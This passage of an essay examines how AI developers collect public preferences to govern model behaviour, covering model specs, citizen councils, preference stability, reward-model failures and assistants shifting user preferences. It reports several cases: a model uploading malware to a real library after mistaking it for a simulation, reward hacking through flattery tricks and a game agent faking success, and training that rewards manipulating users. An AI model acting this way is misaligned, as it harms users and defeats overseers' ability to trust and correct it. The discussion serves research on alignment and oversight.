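| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, candidate or party, if it doesn't manipulate people | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
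| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It matched OpenAI's intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

Two months later, OpenAI said it would allow erotica for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against heavy criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). OpenAI still refuses to help with political targeting. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibits campaign messages written for individuals or segments of voters, even if a person reviews them first.

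The participants' influence was therefore small. They confirmed most of the document and helped to clarify its wording, but where many of them wanted a real change, OpenAI decided whether and when to make it. OpenAI had a good reason for refusing political targeting. Someone who compares four answers to one prompt can't see what happens when a million voters each receive a different message. The participants might have agreed if someone had explained this to them, but the study asked for quick individual judgements and gave them no chance to discuss the risks.

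OpenAI admits that it did not check its final proposals with the participants, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. It could easily have fixed this by showing each participant the old wording, the new wording and an answer that each would produce, and asking which they preferred. OpenAI also admits that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find the automated parts hard to understand.

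Both projects looked for preferences that most participants shared. OpenAI left disagreement among participants to future research, and Huang and colleagues filtered it out with a consensus score. Neither project has yet had to decide a case like the business plan, in which sixty people want one thing and forty want another.

### Who should have the final say

For now, the companies decide how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of the text, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), the company refined it from an internal document once known as Claude's "soul" and consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers,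 including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. The reviewers could advise but had no vote. Zittrain noted that Anthropic openly says the document is not a constitution in the legal sense, meaning one that comes from the governed.

There is a reasonable case for expert drafting. OpenAI argues that nobody can keep in mind all of a model's behaviour, the training that produces it and the consequences, so a document needs contributors who each understand a part. Someone also has to notice when principles that look harmless on their own conflict. The case for fixed limits is stronger. OpenAI's hard rules cover catastrophic risks, physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the order in which the model obeys instructions. If 60% of a sample voted to let a model explain how to build a bomb, the people at risk would include many who never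 took part.

But this argument covers only a small part of what the documents contain. Having a model ask before it criticises a business plan, for example, would not cause a catastrophe. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first questioning whether such a company is ethical. Most people may well want this, but it is a judgement about how much unrequested criticism an assistant should offer, and engineers and lawyers have no special authority on that subject. A developer could keep control of the hard rules and let the public settle many of the defaults. The developer and the public would still have to agree on which rules belong in which category, which is hard for topics such as erotica and political persuasion.

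In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other companies. He proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test models trained on each one and warn the council about risks. Companies would not have to adopt any of the three, but only those that did could sell their models to the federal government.

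The plan leaves drafting to experts and gives citizens a real decision, which neither of the two projects did. Its main weakness is that companies could write most of the drafts, and the council can only choose from the drafts submitted. The government body that assesses the drafts would also help write the council's training material. The plan also applies to only one country, while the models have users around the world.

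The council would need its own aggregation rule. Suppose 60 members favour constitutions that stress candour and 40 favour ones that stress restraint. If the council filled each of the three places by majority vote, the 60 would choose all three. Under a proportional rule, they would choose two and the 40 would choose one. Since the three constitutions are presumably meant to offer a choice, the proportional rule seems better.

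Even a constitution with full public support would not guarantee that the model follows it. The Harvard Gazette reports that Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. The upload arguably broke one of the constitution's hard constraints. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said he could not claim that Claude follows the document all the time.

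## Whether the learned preferences hold over time and for more capable AI

A model that follows its constitution perfectly could still go wrong because people have changed their minds since the developer asked them, or because nobody asked them about the kind of situation it now faces. A developer can look for such problems by asking the same people again, testing the reward model on unfamiliar cases, training a system intensively to score highly on the reward model, and checking whether the system changes what its users want.

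### Asking the same people again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, they analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so participants would be less likely to recognise them.

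Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but only 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones. Even a model that always predicted each participant's usual answer would therefore be wrong about 12–14% of the answers to the controversial pairs. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. They were least consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities. This is awkward for researchers, because close cases reveal the most about how someone weighs one consideration against another.

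Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to so few answers, since the figure was only 89% even for simulated people who followed a fixed rule.

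There is less evidence about chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. (They could also call the answers about the same, so some of the mismatches may not be reversals.)

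The sample is tiny, but the result shows how low a reward model's maximum accuracy might be. If people are equally inconsistent on every pair, a 68% match between their first and second answers means that they give their usual answer 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), so a perfect model would be right 80% of the time. If they are instead certain about 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, their answers still match 68% of the time, but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. A developer whose reward model is stuck at 70% accuracy should therefore retest the respondents before concluding that the model is at fault.

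Some changes of mind are improvements, and a developer would want to keep those. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) gave 288 people six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. When the participants answered again about a week later, they reversed 14% of their judgements. In a third round, those who had changed their judgements before were more likely to change them again. Less than a fifth of the reversals came from participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma. Most of the reversals therefore look more like wavering than the result of reflection.

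*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found a more ambiguous pattern among 404 people who answered kidney questions in at least three sessions. Some participants increasingly relied on the trait they considered most important. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or got tired and stopped reading about the other traits. As with other attempts to separate wants from mistakes, we can't tell which from their choices alone. This matters in practice because one type of model mispredicted the least stable participants' answers 16 percentage points more often than those of the most stable.

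Wavering does less damage to estimates for a whole population, because people who switch in opposite directions partly cancel out. If 70% of people usually choose A over C and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, about 64% will choose A, which is still a majority but understates A's usual support. A change in the public's totals would be more worrying if it were too large to be chance and no event or argument explained it. OpenAI reported in 2024 that many of the teams it had funded found that public opinion changed frequently, even from day to day, but it gave no figures in its summary for the size of the changes.

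### Trying the reward model on unfamiliar cases

People's answers about chatbots may not apply to an AI agent that acts on its own. A respondent may choose C, in which the chatbot says nothing about the business plan, because the user will reread the plan before sending it to the bank. That reason no longer holds if an agent writes the plan, applies for the loan and orders stock overnight. The respondent's values are the same, but a reward model trained on the chatbot answers has learned to favour silence, perhaps without learning that this depends on the user rereading the plan. The agent also affects people who never asked for its help, such as the lender. It may also take hundreds of small steps, each of which looks harmless on its own.

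The study of memory gives a modest example of a new ability that older preference data didn't cover. Its 87 participants compared answers that drew on their personal details with answers that did not. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42% of the time. Existing reward models, given the same details, chose the personalised answer substantially more often than participants did, and correctly predicted participants' clear preferences only 59% of the time on average. A small model trained on other participants' judgements predicted them correctly 73% of the time, so new judgements about this ability were more useful for predicting preferences than a large stock of older ones.

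Reward models can fail on much smaller changes. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether they adjust when different prompts call for different styles of answer. For example, one prompt might ask for the precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Three Skywork reward models picked the better answer in 65–70% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models that learn from a weaker model's labels. One training method did very well on the safety dataset used for training but transferred negatively to another dataset about harmless answers. Both datasets concern chatbots, so they probably differ much less than a chatbot differs from an agent that can spend money.

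Testing on kinds of cases left out of the training data can reveal such failures, but picking those cases at random is inefficient. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search a large pool of prompts for the pairs of answers on which two reward models disagree most. If people clearly prefer one answer in a pair, at least one of the models must be wrong about that pair. The method can't find mistakes that both models make, which are likely if the models learned from the same data.

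Respondents may say that an agent should never interrupt them, then wish it had when they see what it bought. Before a developer relies on answers about imagined agents, it should show some respondents a full record of what an agent did and ask the same questions again. If many of them change their answers, the problem is in the original data, and a better reward model won't fix it.

### Training hard against an imperfect score

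A reward model can pass both tests and still give bad results in training, because training favours the answers with the highest scores. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, perhaps a kind of flattery, that gets the top score although users would hate it. This barely affects the reward model's accuracy on a random sample. But if a developer generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chosen answer contains the trick 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers this rises to 63%, and with 5,000 to more than 99%. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

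The standard experiment dates from 2023, when Gao and colleagues let a fixed reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against those, and checked the results with the original judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe what happened. The true score at first rose roughly with the square root of K, a measure of how far the trained system's answers had moved from those of the untrained one, and then declined. (Always keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a K of about 5.9.)

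Overoptimisation persists with later methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that it also occurs when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and when they use a reward model only to choose among finished answers. It can begin before training has completed one pass through the preference data.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the average improvement over the untrained system can't exceed

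σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit and may exploit errors. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this happens at a K of about 8.7, and the limit is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ.

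To test the rule, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained much smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its choices. Improvement grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, and the formula explained 97–99% of the variation. This strongly supports the shape of the curve, but because the judge was again a machine, the experiment couldn't show how soon people would notice a decline. The theory also treats the values of different answers as independent, whereas a real reward model can learn something about one answer from judgements of another. And it assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs without knowing which answers are good. That assumption doesn't hold for comparisons of the current system's own answers, like those Meta collected in weekly batches for Llama 2.

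To test whether the reward model still reflects human preferences, people compare the system's new answers with those from the previous checkpoint at intervals during training. The developer stops training when the reward score rises but people no longer prefer the new answers. Detecting a 55/45 preference takes 783 judgements, so ten checks would need fewer than 8,000. The tricks that raise the reward score may also fool people, especially if the system has become more persuasive, so some of the judges should get extra time and a list of known tricks.

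*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many involving flaws in an objective. In one, a game-playing system sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game that made it appear to succeed. We can't tell from these accounts how often such behaviour happens, but they are a useful source of tricks for that list.

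### When the assistant changes what people want

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that the AI system people use affects their preferences, whereas the tests so far treat preferences as independent of the system. They describe preferences as layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and personal commitments to general values. In their account, all of these layers change with experience, which includes using an assistant every day.

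Suppose users rate candour and flattery out of 10, at the start and after a year with one of two assistants. The ratings are invented:

| When users give the rating | Candour | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 5 |
| After a year with a candid assistant | 8 | 4 |
| After a year with a flattering assistant | 3 | 9 |

A developer who follows the users' original preferences will choose the candid assistant, but one who wants the highest rating at the end of the year will choose the flattering one, because it makes users easier to please. Training for later satisfaction can therefore reward manipulation, even if nobody intends it.

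But following the original preferences can preserve a mistake. Other users may start by rating candour 3 and flattery 8, then rate candour 9 after a year of useful warnings. In both cases, the assistant changed people until they approved of it, and the ratings don't show which change was manipulation and which was learning.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding which preferences count and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious. Keswani and colleagues discuss technical remedies, such as giving recent choices more weight or using training methods that tolerate noisy answers. Weighting recent choices suits people who have changed their minds, while tolerating noise suits people who are merely inconsistent, so a developer needs to know why answers changed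 before choosing between them.

Kanwal and Tran propose controlling influence itself instead. They want people's values to develop coherently, with good information and protection from manipulation, in ways that people accept on reflection and that leave them more able to act for themselves. These aims are sensible but can conflict. For example, someone may fully endorse a change that depended on false information. Someone also has to decide what counts as manipulation, and the company that profits from the assistant is a poor choice.

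AI can shift opinions in the short term. Hackenburg and colleagues showed this for deliberate persuasion, though most of the effect had faded months later. Hewitt and colleagues found shifts after ten-minute chats about policy. Both studies tested single conversations, so they don't show whether months of ordinary use change what people want from an assistant, which is what a developer needs to know.

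A developer could test whether an assistant changes its users' preferences by randomly giving them a candid or a restrained version for six months and asking both groups the same questions before and after. If each group comes to prefer the style it received, the assistant is helping to create the preferences it is supposed to follow. The developer could then show users how their answers changed, let them try the other style and ask which they want to keep. It should also ask users at the start which kinds of influence they would accept, because an assistant that changes people's preferences may also lead them to approve of the change.

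Until there are such results, it seems safest not to reward a system for preference changes it causes. A developer can judge the system by preferences collected beforehand and revise that standard only at set times, using evidence from people with different amounts of exposure to the system. This removes the incentive to change preferences for the worse, though it will also delay some good changes.

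### Doing nothing when people disagree

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell propose that when people disagree, the system should fall back on waiting for more deliberation, unless some action is reasonable on either view. They acknowledge that waiting is sometimes impossible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed has to dodge left or right at once. But for long-term safety, they think inaction is usually available and hopefully safe, because it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

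Asking the user first works well when the action is hard to undo, waiting costs little and someone can answer. An agent that is unsure at night whether to submit a loan application can ask the user in the morning. If there is a 40% chance that the user would object, and an unwanted application costs $1,000 to undo, submitting it without asking has an expected cost of $400. Asking is then better if the delay costs $50. But if the offer expires at midnight and is worth $5,000 to a user who wants it, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 × $5,000 = $3,000, which is more than the $400 expected cost of submitting.

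In the kidney example, a hospital can't wait for the public to agree, because a donated kidney soon becomes unusable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that even if the person choosing is indifferent between two patients, the patients still care who gets the kidney. A hospital could break ties by lottery or time on the waiting list, but it would have to choose that rule in advance.

Inaction also becomes less safe as people come to depend on a system. If a hospital has replaced its night staff with an AI monitor, switching the monitor off leaves patients unmonitored. Stopping a task halfway can be worse than finishing it or never starting, as when an agent has cancelled one insurance policy but not yet bought the next.

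Asking the user also has limits. An agent that makes 500 decisions a day and is unsure about 2% of them would ask ten questions a day, and many users would soon approve everything without reading it. The user also can't answer on the lender's behalf. A more basic problem is that the system has to detect when a situation is unfamiliar, and reward models can be wrong in such situations without any sign of uncertainty. Disagreement between several reward models is a useful warning, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

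The fallback therefore needs as much research as any other behaviour. For each kind of task, a developer can ask people what the system should do if nobody replies within an hour, and whether it should finish, undo or freeze what it has started. "Do nothing" will often be the right answer, but people should choose it after considering what would happen as a result.

### Repeating the survey

Developers can catch some changes in preference by asking the public again at regular intervals. The public seems to want this. In one OpenAI-funded project, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that the policy for an AI system should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI's abilities develop.

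Collecting all 1.94 million answers again would cost just over $1 million in payments, but a smaller survey could track the main results. To detect a five-point change on a question, researchers need about 1,565 answers in each round. For 200 core cases, with 20 comparisons in each $11 survey, that comes to 15,650 surveys and about $172,000 a round, or $690,000 a year if the survey runs every three months. At the 5% level, about ten of the 200 cases would appear to change in each round by chance, so researchers should ask again about any case that appears to change before anyone retrains the model.

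Surveying new people each round can't show whether individuals have changed their minds, so some people should answer in every round, but they are hard to keep. Keswani and colleagues paid $12 an hour, but of the 1,410 people who took part, only 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions. Those who stay are probably more conscientious than the rest and may be more consistent. A survey that combines returning and new respondents would help show how much this affects the results.

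New survey rounds should also include cases about the AI systems' new abilities. If most respondents already use AI assistants, their answers will reflect any influence those assistants have had. When an answer changes, researchers can show returning respondents their earlier choice and the best arguments on both sides, then ask which answer they stand by. If most keep the new one, the developer has a much better reason to update the model than a shift in the percentages alone would provide.
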